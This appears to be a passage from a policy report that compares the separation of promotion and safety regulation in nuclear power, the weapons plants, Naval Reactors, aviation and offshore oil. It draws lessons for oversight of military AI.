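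The Senate committee heard from environmental and citizens' groups that feared a pro-nuclear bias in the research agency and wanted a stronger regulator. It then rewrote much of the bill. Its version required the Senate to confirm every commissioner and gave the regulator its own research office, with guaranteed access to the energy agency's laboratories.

The committee's report is ambiguous about how much the conflict of interest mattered. Its summary lists separation as an "additional purpose", after better energy research and stronger regulation, but a later chapter calls it "a basic purpose". Wellock and Boyle, whose book is the first detailed account of how the act passed, also describe several causes. In a Department of Energy announcement (2025), Boyle stressed the "various factors" behind the breakup.

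The dates suggest that the energy crisis determined when Congress split the commission. The complaint about the two roles was almost as old as the 1954 act, and Nixon ignored it in his first plan even though the dispute over radiation was already well under way. But the crisis does not explain why regulation got its own agency. A government that wanted energy quickly could have moved the licensing staff into the new research agency with everyone else. The Senate committee described separation as a response to "growing criticism" of a basic conflict. That seems right, though the conflict of interest had more influence on how Congress split the commission than on when.

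By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it, according to the NRC. Chet Holifield sponsored the bill that President Ford signed on October 11, according to the memo sent to Ford with it (the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974)). Holifield was a keen promoter of nuclear power, but even he could want a separate regulator, if only because the public might believe it.

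### Who got what

The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the national laboratories, the breeder programme, uranium enrichment and nuclear weapons. The NRC took over the licensing and inspection of civilian reactors and nuclear materials.

Regulation had been a much smaller job than development. In 1969 it received 3.8 percent of the commission's combined spending on regulating and developing civilian reactors. By 1974 the share had risen to 14 percent, and about 1,400 of the commission's 7,439 employees worked on regulation. The Senate committee expected the new regulator's operating budget to be $125 million in its first year, up from $54 million, largely because the regulator would take over safety research.

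The final act kept the regulator's research office. Regulators who needed to know whether emergency cooling worked could now commission the experiments themselves, although the other agency owned many of the laboratories. Congress also required companies to report dangerous defects. It allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a kind of protection Price had never had.

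The NRC was also more open about its doubts than the old commission, which had treated an earlier accident study very differently in 1965. In October 1975 the NRC published the final version of a study of reactor accidents that the old commission had ordered in 1972. Norman Rasmussen, the engineering professor who led the work, concluded that the risk was very small compared with that of fires, dam failures or air crashes. Critics inside and outside the agency objected that the data did not support the comparisons in the study's summary. In January 1979 the NRC publicly withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

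For nuclear weapons, though, the split left the research agency responsible for both production and the safety of the plants. The largest share of the money that moved from the commission to the agency, $1.54 billion, was for military development and production, slightly more than the $1.45 billion for civilian energy. The Senate committee expected the agency to carry on the weapons work "in much the same manner" as before, and asked only for a one-year study of whether the Defense Department should take it over. In 1977 weapons production and plant safety both passed to the new Department of Energy.

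In 1974, Congress separated promotion from safety regulation for reactors that made electricity, but it left one agency responsible for both for nuclear weapons. The split is therefore a limited precedent for military AI.

### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

The new regulator faced its hardest test four years later, on March 28, 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The instruments did not clearly show the operators what was happening. Emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators reduced it to a trickle, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

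The equipment performed better than the regulator. The NRC, like the old commission, had concentrated on a break in a large pipe and given little thought to small faults that operators might make worse. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and passed on the lesson. During the emergency, the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode. Thousands fled as the news spread, before the NRC worked out that the vessel held too little oxygen for the hydrogen to burn.

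President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not provide an acceptable level of safety. It found the agency so absorbed in licensing new plants that it neglected the ones already running. It also saw evidence that the NRC retained some of the old promotional philosophy and had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. Carter kept five commissioners but gave their chairman more power.

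The evidence does not prove that separation had failed. Nearly all of the NRC's staff and functions came from the old regulatory division, and habits formed over twenty years were unlikely to disappear in four. The failure to learn from other plants' malfunctions was also partly due to a lack of competence, which separation does not fix.

After the accident, the NRC stopped granting operating licences until February 1980. It tightened operator training, set up an office to study reports from working plants, and arranged to keep at least two inspectors at every site. Nobody can know whether the old commission would have accepted such a long pause, but in 1971 it rushed out its interim cooling criteria partly to keep licensing moving.

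The split also did not prevent regulatory capture, even though the NRC had no formal duty to promote the industry. In late 2001, for example, it let the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone shutting down the reactor for a crack inspection. During the inspection early the next year, workers found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part because it wanted to spare the owner expense.

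### The complaint that the NRC blocks new reactors

Supporters of nuclear power often make the opposite complaint, that a regulator whose only job is safety has reason to ask for too much, because it gets blamed for accidents but not for plants that were never built. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, argues that the 1974 act probably did more than any other law to slow nuclear power. It also argues that Congress lost expert staff who understood the value of the technology when it abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

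The incentive is real, but it does not explain the record very well. Companies complained just as bitterly about licensing before the split, when one commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970, and one utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". After the split, the NRC gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years from August 1980. But American utilities ordered no new plants between 1978 and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

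Some of the strongest opposition also came from outside the NRC. New York State refused to take part in emergency planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, saying that nobody could evacuate the island, while the NRC granted the plant a low-power licence. In 2012 the NRC licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and most of the delay arose during construction. Stricter rules must have raised the cost of plants after 1979 and so discouraged some orders, but it is hard to argue that they were the main cause.

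In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic recommend the 1954 nuclear framework as a model for AI because it put a single federal authority in charge and encouraged commercial development. But Congress separated these features in 1974, when it kept a single federal regulator for civilian reactors and took away only its duty to promote them.

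### Has promotion returned?

The NRC survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s, as Wellock and Boyle recount. More recently, in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. This is close to the balance that the old commission was meant to strike under the 1954 act, but it is weaker than a duty to promote, because a regulator can work quickly and avoid unnecessary rules without favoring approval.

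President Trump went further on May 23, 2025, when he issued Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He complained that the agency tried to protect people from remote risks without weighing the drawbacks of its caution. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency "to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development".

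In February 2025 Trump had also put independent agencies' significant rules under White House review. In June he dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had acted without cause and against the law. If a president can remove commissioners at will, the protection Congress wrote into the 1974 act has little effect.

The NRC's priorities soon changed. When its funding lapsed in the autumn of 2025, the agency suspended normal operations. A notice on its website exempted work "necessary to maintain critical health and safety functions" and activities specified in Trump's order.

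In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, as Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. A September proposal covered oversight as well as licensing, and existing plants as well as new ones, according to gHale (2026) in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. The stated goals were to remove outdated requirements, allow more flexibility and match rules more closely to risk. Those are legitimate aims for any regulator, and removing a rule that adds cost without adding safety is an improvement regardless of who does it.

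Two narrower changes bear more directly on independence. In October the NRC finished its first major revision of reactor rules under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Companies may now support commercial applications with analyses and test data from demonstration reactors in Energy and War department programmes. The NRC listed "use and deployment" of nuclear technology among the rule's benefits.

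Ignoring good test data would be wasteful, and applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and point out any differences in design, site or hazards. But both departments want their reactors to succeed, as Shaw's division did, so a lot will depend on whether NRC staff can examine the original data and run their own analyses.

The November change affects the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who had warned about the Fermi reactor. To meet the order's deadlines, the NRC is focusing the committee's reviews on matters important to safety, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supporting the change.

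The Fermi breeder would certainly have qualified as novel. The problem of a molten core breaking through the containment building is harder to classify, because it arose as manufacturers enlarged a familiar type of reactor. The advisory committee was the first to raise the alarm about it, in the 1960s. "Emerging safety issues" remain within the committee's scope, but somebody has to notice an issue before anyone can refer it, and experts who review fewer ordinary plants will have fewer chances to notice one.

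Promotion has therefore partly returned. The NRC still does not develop reactors or build weapons, and Congress has not repealed the separation of 1974. But the president now expects the NRC to help the industry grow, and can press it to do so through deadlines, reviews of its rules and the threat of dismissal. This pressure comes from above the agency, whereas in the old commission it came from the five commissioners, who were responsible for both promotion and regulation. The president's changes are too recent to show whether reactors will be less safe.

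## Nuclear weapons plants and navy reactors: military programmes outside the civil regulator

In 1974 Congress left two military programmes outside the new civil regulator. One made nuclear weapons, and the other designed and ran the reactors in the navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. In both, the people responsible for production also judged safety and did most of their work in secret. The weapons plants contaminated large areas of land, while the navy has an excellent reactor safety record. Critics of the Pentagon's AI arrangements worry most about a dual mandate and secrecy, which were present in both the programme that succeeded and the one that failed.

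### The weapons plants

The Energy Department owned the weapons plants, needed their output and wrote their safety rules, while contractors ran them. The law still describes the Energy Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of these sites. Until 1988 no outside body routinely checked their nuclear safety.

Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium, and Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped it into bomb cores. In 1986 the Department of Energy released about 19,000 pages of Hanford records. They showed that the site had put large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air in the 1940s and 1950s, once deliberately. FBI agents raided Rocky Flats in June 1989 to look for evidence of environmental crimes, and in 1992 Rockwell, the plant's former contractor, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $18.5 million.

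AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* describes 40 years of environmental and health problems at plants from Washington state to South Carolina, which Congress investigated after press reports in the 1980s. Hanford is still the most contaminated site in the Western Hemisphere, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* (2026).

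The dual mandate probably explains only part of this. Much of the contamination dates from the Second World War and the early Cold War, when industry in general handled waste badly and the government wanted bombs urgently. The dual mandate better explains why the problems took so long to come out, because the people who knew about them were also responsible for production and almost nobody else had the right to look.

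### A board that can advise but not order

In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to monitor the weapons plants. The president appoints its five members to five-year terms, with the Senate's consent. They must be civilians and respected experts in nuclear safety, without significant financial ties to the Energy Department or its contractors. No more than three may belong to the same political party. The board can employ up to 130 people.

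The DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) sets out how it turns a safety concern into a formal recommendation:

1. The board inspects. It can station staff at a site, subpoena witnesses and documents, and require the Energy Secretary to send it reports.
2. If it finds a problem, it sends the Secretary a draft recommendation and allows 30 days for comments.
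3. It then sends the final version and publishes it, unless the material is classified. Members of the public have 30 days to comment.
4. Within 45 days of publication, the Secretary must accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and publish the answer. The board can allow another 45 days.
5. If the Secretary rejects it, the board either repeats or revises it. The Secretary has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to six committees of Congress.
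6. If the Secretary accepts it, the department has 90 days to write a plan and a year to carry it out. If it needs longer, the Secretary must explain the delay to the same committees.

An accepted recommendation can therefore take almost a year and a half to go from first draft to finished work, even if everyone meets every deadline. The process is faster for an imminent or severe threat, when the board also writes to the president, who makes the decision. The Secretary can also report that a recommendation is impracticable because of the budget, or that it would interfere with meeting the required number of weapons.

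The board cannot license a plant, fine a contractor or stop work. Congress specified that the board's review of a new building may not delay construction. Its power depends on the Secretary not wanting to reject expert safety advice in public. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests the board as a model for overseeing a government AI project, but would give the new version binding powers.

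Congress has considered a stronger step for the weapons plants, which is to have an outside body regulate them. A 1997 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code, told the board to report on its role in the department's "decision to establish external regulation" of the plants. That did not happen, and the Secretary still regulates them.

For a long time public advice seemed to be enough, until the department rejected a 2019 recommendation on the tritium plants at Savannah River in South Carolina, which handle a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. AllGov's profile, which says the department had never formally rejected a recommendation, is now out of date.

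The earlier run of acceptances may mean that the board was persuasive, or that the board avoided recommending anything the department would refuse. Accepting a recommendation is also much easier than carrying it out. In the first half of 2026, the department met none of the commitments due under its plans for open recommendations.

### The dispute over access

In 2018 the department issued an order giving itself, rather than the board, the power to decide what the board needed to see. The order also let officials withhold drafts and internal deliberations. Congress responded in December 2019. According to the U.S. Code, it replaced the board's right to "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access", whatever hazard category the department had given a building. The Secretary can now refuse information only to a person who lacks the right clearance or doesn't need it for their duties. The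 board and the Secretary must each report refusals to Congress twice a year.

This settlement lasted a few years. In July 2025 the DNFSB (2025) told Congress that it had no refusals to report for the previous six months. That autumn, more requests from the board's staff began to go unanswered. On March 10, 2026, two senior department officials told site managers not to give the board draft safety standards and to send any doubtful request to headquarters for legal review.

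In an April letter to the Secretary, the DNFSB (2026) made two arguments for access that seem stronger than the department's reading of the statute. The statute gives the board whatever access "the Board considers necessary". It also forbids the board to publish deliberative material, a rule that would be pointless if the board could never receive any. The officials still had some reasonable points. Congress made the board an adviser and excluded from its remit the safety of the weapons themselves and buildings without a defence nuclear role. The department also has its own duty to keep its sites safe, and the Secretary needs confidential advice.

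In its July report to Congress, the DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit refusals in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history. Some of the most serious cases concern the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. Board staff wanted to review the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives, where stray current could be very dangerous. The department paused its cooperation while it considered whether the board had the power to conduct the review, and the board could not complete the review. The department also permanently exempted two Pantex projects from basic safety requirements, then refused to show the board the technical reviews behind the exemptions.

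The board can still publicise problems it learns of. In the summer of 2026 it told Congress about a fire at Los Alamos in a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium. It was the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023, according to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026). Most of the glove boxes lacked the automatic fire suppression that the rules require, and the board could not make the laboratory install it.

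In August 2026 the department revised 46 of its own operating directives and cancelled four, which it described as a move from checking procedures to judging performance. The board had asked in March to see draft changes to safety standards but got no answer. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the department's inspector general whether contractors had drafted any of the new wording. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still lacked full access to information about the department's Nevada site that month.

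#### One member out of five

The board has not had all five members since before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to its inspector general (DNFSB OIG, 2025). It needs three for a quorum. Its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving two members. The acting chair, Thomas Summers, reached the end of his second term that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*, 2025).

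For a year after the board loses its quorum, the chair can use the board's powers alone, but needs another member's agreement to issue a recommendation or open an investigation. Lee was the only member from October 2025, so she could do neither, and her authority to act alone expired in January 2026. The board can now essentially offer only nonbinding advice, as The Spokesman-Review had warned. A formal recommendation doesn't bind the Secretary either, but the Secretary must answer it publicly. Some department officials have cited the missing quorum as a reason not to respond to the board, although their duty to cooperate applies with or without a quorum.

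The 2019 law that strengthened the board's access is part of the problem, because it also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2025). A member may stay if leaving would leave the board without a quorum, but the board had already lost its quorum when Summers left. A president who doesn't fill a vacancy only has to explain why to a Senate committee, and can therefore disable the board without dismissing anyone.

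Earlier assessments found that the board had become less effective, largely because its members got on badly. GAO reports that it has since fixed most of the issues.

### Naval Reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover created the navy's reactor programme and led it for more than three decades. When he left in early 1982, President Reagan issued Executive Order 12344 (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*) to preserve the way it worked. One director, who may be an officer or a civilian, controls the reactors from first research to final disposal. The director supervises the programme's two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, which develop the technology. The director's office specifies, buys and inspects the equipment and certifies the finished plant. It also trains the crews on working prototypes, and the director has a say in who runs each reactor. The same director sets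 and enforces the safety standards that protect the crew, other workers and the public.

Naval Reactors (2025) calls this "total responsibility". It is a more complete dual mandate than the Atomic Energy Commission's, because the commission had a separate regulatory staff.

The director of the navy's reactor programme holds posts in both the navy and the Energy Department. In the navy, the director reports to the top officer, the Chief of Naval Operations, and can go directly to the Secretary of the Navy. In the Energy Department, the director has ranked since 1999 as a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which also runs the weapons plants. The term is eight years, and the two departments' secretaries must agree to end it early, so an admiral who wants a reactor back at sea before it is ready can't simply have the director replaced.

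In 1984 Congress provided that the order governing the navy's reactor programme would stay in force "until changed by law", according to the U.S. Code. A later president therefore cannot cancel it, although presidents can normally cancel their predecessors' orders. In December 2025 Congress moved the provision to the part of the code that covers the armed forces. Congress has also excluded the navy's programme from the safety board's oversight.

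The navy's reactors had run for more than 6,200 reactor-years without a radiological incident, according to War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*. The calculation that gave an upper limit on risk of one in 500 per reactor per year for civilian reactors in 1965 gives about one in 2,000 for the navy's reactors.

The record covers only the reactors. The navy lost the nuclear submarines Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, with a combined 228 people aboard, although it did not attribute either loss to a reactor accident. "Without an incident" also slightly overstates the record, because in 2008 the navy disclosed that the submarine Houston had leaked traces of radioactive water for about two years.

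### Why the navy did better

Long tenure is one possible explanation. Rickover was secure enough in the job to make enemies. The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* describes the admiral as "widely despised" in the navy and the defence industry but deeply respected in Congress. Someone with a two-year posting would have found it harder to keep refusing poor work. But Harold Price led the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff for seventeen years without comparable influence, so tenure seems to help only when it comes with power. Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* credits the office's combination of technical competence and authority. Congress could give an AI official a long term and the power to refuse a system. Technical competence would take longer to build, and a long term would also protect a bad appointee.

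The programme also has a narrow job, building compact reactors for one customer, and its staff work with the same designs through decades of use. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) attributes the programme's success to control over the whole life of a reactor, integrated oversight, standard training and a culture of technical rigour. Rickover's management style alone was probably not enough, since Milton Shaw had learned the job under him and Shaw's division at the Atomic Energy Commission still neglected research on emergency cooling.

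Military AI covers a much wider range of technology than Naval Reactors does. Its uses range from budgeting to target selection, and most of it comes from suppliers that keep changing their models. A War on the Rocks article proposes a naval AI organisation modelled on Naval Reactors, partly to get AI to the fleet. Such an office could easily combine promotion with setting safety limits, as Naval Reactors does, but its scope would be as narrow only if it dealt with a single class of system, such as software that recognises ships.

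Another possible explanation is that the navy suffers from its own mistakes. A serious reactor accident would endanger the crew, and the navy might lose a ship. Everyone would soon hear about it and know which office had designed, approved and overseen the reactor. At Hanford, the harm fell on neighbours who often learned of it decades later. This is probably the best explanation of the contrast between the two programmes, because it is where they differ most, while both had secrecy and a dual mandate.

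It is also the explanation that transfers least well to AI. The people most at risk from a badly chosen target are strangers, and after the Minab strike nobody could easily tell how much of the mistake came from software, old records or human judgment. The Pentagon could improve on this by naming one official responsible for each system and keeping records that let investigators trace an error.

Outside review may also have helped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee have reviewed the navy's new reactor designs, although they do not license them. Their advice cannot explain the navy's whole record, because the director makes the final decision. But this kind of review would be easy to copy for AI, with cleared experts examining a system before troops use it, as long as they see the test data and not just a summary.

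A less flattering explanation is that secrecy hides the navy's faults. Many of the favourable accounts come from insiders or official sources. The Energy Department commissioned even the standard history, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990). Outsiders are unlikely to learn about near misses. A large release of radioactivity would be much harder to hide, because the ships visit foreign ports and other governments can measure it. The navy's record is therefore good evidence about serious accidents but weaker evidence about small ones. Secrecy would be a bigger problem for AI, because a wrongly identified target leaves no radiation for another government to measure, and even a well-documented strike doesn't reveal what the software got wrong.

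### The six tests

Naval Reactors does poorly on most of the tests because the director's office reviews its own work. The weapons plants have a separate reviewer and do better, at least on paper. The tests do not predict which programme will have fewer accidents. Most of the contamination at the weapons plants happened before the board existed. The tests are a better guide to how far an outsider can rely on a programme's assurances without just trusting its managers.

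| Test | Weapons plants | Navy reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the limit? | The Energy Department. The board reviews its standards and recommends changes. | The director of Naval Reactors. |
| Who can stop a system? | The Energy Secretary. The board can only advise. | The director, who certifies reactors and enforces the standards. |
| Who funds and staffs the reviewer? | Congress funds the board separately from the department. The board hires its own staff, up to 130 people. | Congress funds the programme through two departments. The reviewers work for the director. |
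| Who appoints and removes its head? | The president appoints board members with the Senate's consent, but can also leave seats empty. | The two departments' secretaries appoint the director with the president's approval, and must agree to end the eight-year term early. |
| What data does it see? | By law, whatever the board considers necessary. In the first half of 2026 the department explicitly refused eight requests. | Everything, because the office produces or collects the data itself. |
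| Who hears its findings? | The Energy Secretary, Congress and the public, except for classified material. | Mainly the navy and the Energy Department. The public depends largely on the programme's own reports. |

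## Aviation and offshore oil: whether other agencies with two tasks failed in the same way

The Atomic Energy Commission is a biased example, because people usually study it as a failure. If a dual mandate tends to weaken safety limits, agencies in other fields should show the same weakness. Economists worked out a plausible reason why a dual mandate would have this effect in the early 1990s.

### Why an office neglects what nobody counts

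Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who has several tasks and an employer who can measure some of them better than others. One of their aims was to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and know that workers would respond to a bonus. A bonus for one task draws effort away from the others, so an employer who cares about hard-to-measure tasks may do better without it.

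*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies the model to government agencies, with Congress as the employer. An agency will tend to neglect a task that is hard to measure and interferes with tasks that are easier to measure.

In an example with invented numbers, an office has 100 staff-days. Fielding a system takes five days and testing it takes another five, so the office can field ten systems and test them all, or field twenty and test none. Each system is worth one point. One untested system in five has a serious fault, which does ten points of harm, and testing catches every fault. The office's superiors see each new system at once, but they learn of only one fault in twenty.

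| | Field ten, test all | Field twenty, test none |
|---|---|---|
| Points for systems fielded | 10 | 20 |
| Expected serious faults | 0 | 4 |
| True value | 10 | 20 − 40 = −20 |
| Value as superiors see it | 10 | 20 − 2 = 18 |

The office looks almost twice as good if it skips the tests, even though the result is a disaster. If superiors learned of a share *p* of the faults, skipping the tests would earn 20 − 40*p* points. That is less than the 10 points for testing only when *p* is more than a quarter, so superiors don't need to see every fault, but they need to see far more than one in twenty.

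Nobody in this example is corrupt or careless. Biber points out that the distortion can appear even when an agency wants exactly what Congress wants, if Congress can't be sure of that and so rewards what it can measure. This makes the problem different from regulatory capture, and possibly more common.

The result changes if testing helps adoption. If troops immediately drop half of the untested systems and superiors count only systems in use, skipping the tests leaves ten systems and two faults. The visible score is then about 9, one point lower than with testing. In that case, the model supports the Pentagon's argument that trust speeds adoption.

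The model doesn't predict that safety will always be the neglected task, or that an accident will follow. It also doesn't show that splitting the tasks between two agencies will help, because a government that rewards production can give the production agency more money and the safety agency less. The model also fits public bodies only loosely. Biber notes that Congress mostly has blunt tools, such as budget cuts and unpleasant hearings, and that using them takes time that Congress hoped to save by delegating the work.

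### The Federal Aviation Administration

When Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958, it told the agency both to foster civil aviation and to keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. Investigators partly blamed the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors or fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. Later that year Congress removed the word "promoting" from the agency's aims for civil aviation and made safety and security the highest priorities.

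The change was smaller than it sounded, because Congress ranked the two tasks but left both with the FAA. Under the federal code of 2000, which Biber quotes, the FAA's administrator still had to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics" as well as safety. In 2009, Biber still counted the FAA among the agencies with conflicting goals.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software that relied on that one sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn about the aircraft did not know this. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those staff.

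The FAA also relied on Boeing employees to do much of the certification work for it. Such delegation is much older than the 1996 law, and it is justified because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to replace them. But it gives the company's staff a dual mandate, since they check the aircraft for the government while working for a firm that wants to sell it. Removing a word from the FAA's statute does not resolve that conflict. Congress addressed it more directly in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees whom manufacturers choose for this work.

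It is hard to find any change in conduct that came from the new wording alone. Of the six tests, the FAA's oversight of the 737 MAX most clearly failed the one about data, because the agency didn't know enough about the software to judge it. An agency with no promotional duty could have made the same mistake if it had depended on Boeing for the same information.

The FAA's wider record is also much better than the two MAX crashes suggest. US airlines went almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. Airlines, manufacturers and pilots deserve much of the credit, but the record shows that an agency can keep some duty to encourage an industry and still oversee a very safe one.

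The multitask model suggests why. When an airliner crashes, the public hears about it within hours, investigators publish the cause, and passengers can choose another airline. Superiors therefore learn about far more than a quarter of serious failures. The navy's reactors had a similar advantage. The 737 MAX was an exception because its fault stayed hidden until the first crash.

### The Minerals Management Service

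The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982 to solve two problems. The US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, had been collecting oil and gas royalties so badly that a commission estimated the loss at several hundred million dollars a year. The Survey had also shared the management of offshore drilling with the Bureau of Land Management, and the two agencies duplicated some work and overlooked other work.

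The Survey's failure fits the multitask model a little awkwardly, because money is easier to count than almost anything else a government handles, although unreported royalties are harder. In *Structured to Fail?*, a Harvard dissertation that became a book in 2017, Carrigan (2012) attributes the neglect to the Survey's scientific focus. This explanation suggests that a profession's idea of its real work can matter as much as what superiors measure.

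The new service had two main divisions. One, based mostly in Colorado, collected revenue. The other, based largely in Louisiana, leased seabed to oil companies and also regulated their drilling.

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The accident killed 11 workers (NRDC, *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*) and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that the Minerals Management Service had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and would be broken up. Revenue collection went to a new office in 2010. In 2011, leasing went to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. Both bureaus stayed in the Interior Department, so the separation was weaker than the one Congress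 made for civilian nuclear power in 1974.

#### Did collecting money weaken the regulator?

Carrigan found little evidence that collecting royalties weakened the agency's safety regulation, though many critics thought it had, because royalties gave the agency a reason to want more drilling. The offshore and revenue divisions had different staff, systems and locations, and they cooperated so poorly that the offshore division often failed to pass on production figures that the revenue division needed. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises the argument as being that, if anything, regulation hindered revenue collection. The two divisions also seem to have competed for money, since the offshore budget tended to fall when the revenue budget rose between 1983 and 2009.

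From 1997, Congress let the service keep some of the rent that companies paid for their leases. Despite the apparent conflict of interest, the service gained nothing from going easy on working rigs, because companies paid this rent only on leases that were not yet producing. Congress also fixed the amount in advance.

The service also had an ethical problem. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that revenue staff had accepted gifts from oil companies and that two of them had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The worst behaviour was in the revenue division, as Carrigan stresses, but in 2010 the inspector general also described gifts and hunting trips at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana, which oversaw offshore operations, though these had stopped by 2007. One employee there said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and that some had known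 the people they inspected all their lives. Such ties can lead to regulatory capture, and a separate safety agency hiring from the same towns would face the same risk.

#### Did leasing weaken the regulator?

This is the more serious conflict, because the same division leased the seabed to oil companies and regulated what they did there. The presidential commission that investigated the spill concluded in 2011 that combining leasing and safety had caused "internal tensions and a confusion of goals" and made the agency more vulnerable to outside pressure.

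Carrigan accepts that the conditions for a conflict existed, but *Structured to Fail?* argues that leasing won because nearly everyone with power over the agency wanted more oil. In 1995 Congress reduced royalties on deepwater drilling, and in 2006 it gave the agency a year to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf for lease, most of which had previously been closed. Spending on leasing and on finding new reserves grew by 3.7 percent a year from 1996 to 2009, compared with 2.3 percent for regulation.

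Congress also largely stopped asking about safety. In the service's first 13 years, its staff testified at 21 hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation. In the next 15 years they testified at one, which was mainly about drilling on land. The public's priorities had shifted too. According to Gallup, Americans who put the environment ahead of economic growth outnumbered those who put growth first by almost four to one in 1991, but were a minority by early 2010.

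For these reasons, Carrigan doubts that a separate regulator would have behaved very differently. Congress and the president could have pressured it through the same budgets and laws, and if it had resisted, critics might have called it a rogue agency.

This argument seems right about the source of the pressure but too pessimistic about how well a separate agency could resist it. The head of a safety agency has no lease sales to deliver, and outsiders can see if the agency's budget shrinks. Carrigan concedes that dividing the two tasks could help if it protected officials from political pressure, and the commission's finding about outside pressure suggests that separation might have helped. Neither argument settles whether a separate regulator would have prevented this blowout, which also depended on decisions by the companies drilling the well.

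### Joined, split and joined again

The Interior Department has now reversed part of the split. It announced the plan in April 2026, and on July 10 Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, that put leasing and safety back into one bureau. Revenue collection stays separate to avoid "any future potential conflicts of interest".

If Carrigan is right, the department has kept apart the two tasks that interfered least with each other on safety, and rejoined the two that more plausibly conflict. It has a case for doing so, and its order leaves existing safety rules in force. The department argues in the order that two bureaus with overlapping staff duplicated management and computer systems, and that one bureau can consider safety at every stage, from leasing to the removal of old platforms. Carrigan thinks reformers overlook benefits like these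 when they split an agency.

The order's account of the past is less convincing. It says that reviews of the disaster blamed operational failures by companies, "not organizational deficiencies" within the old service. Companies' failures may well have been the main cause, but the 2011 commission also found organisational deficiencies in the combination of tasks that the order restores.

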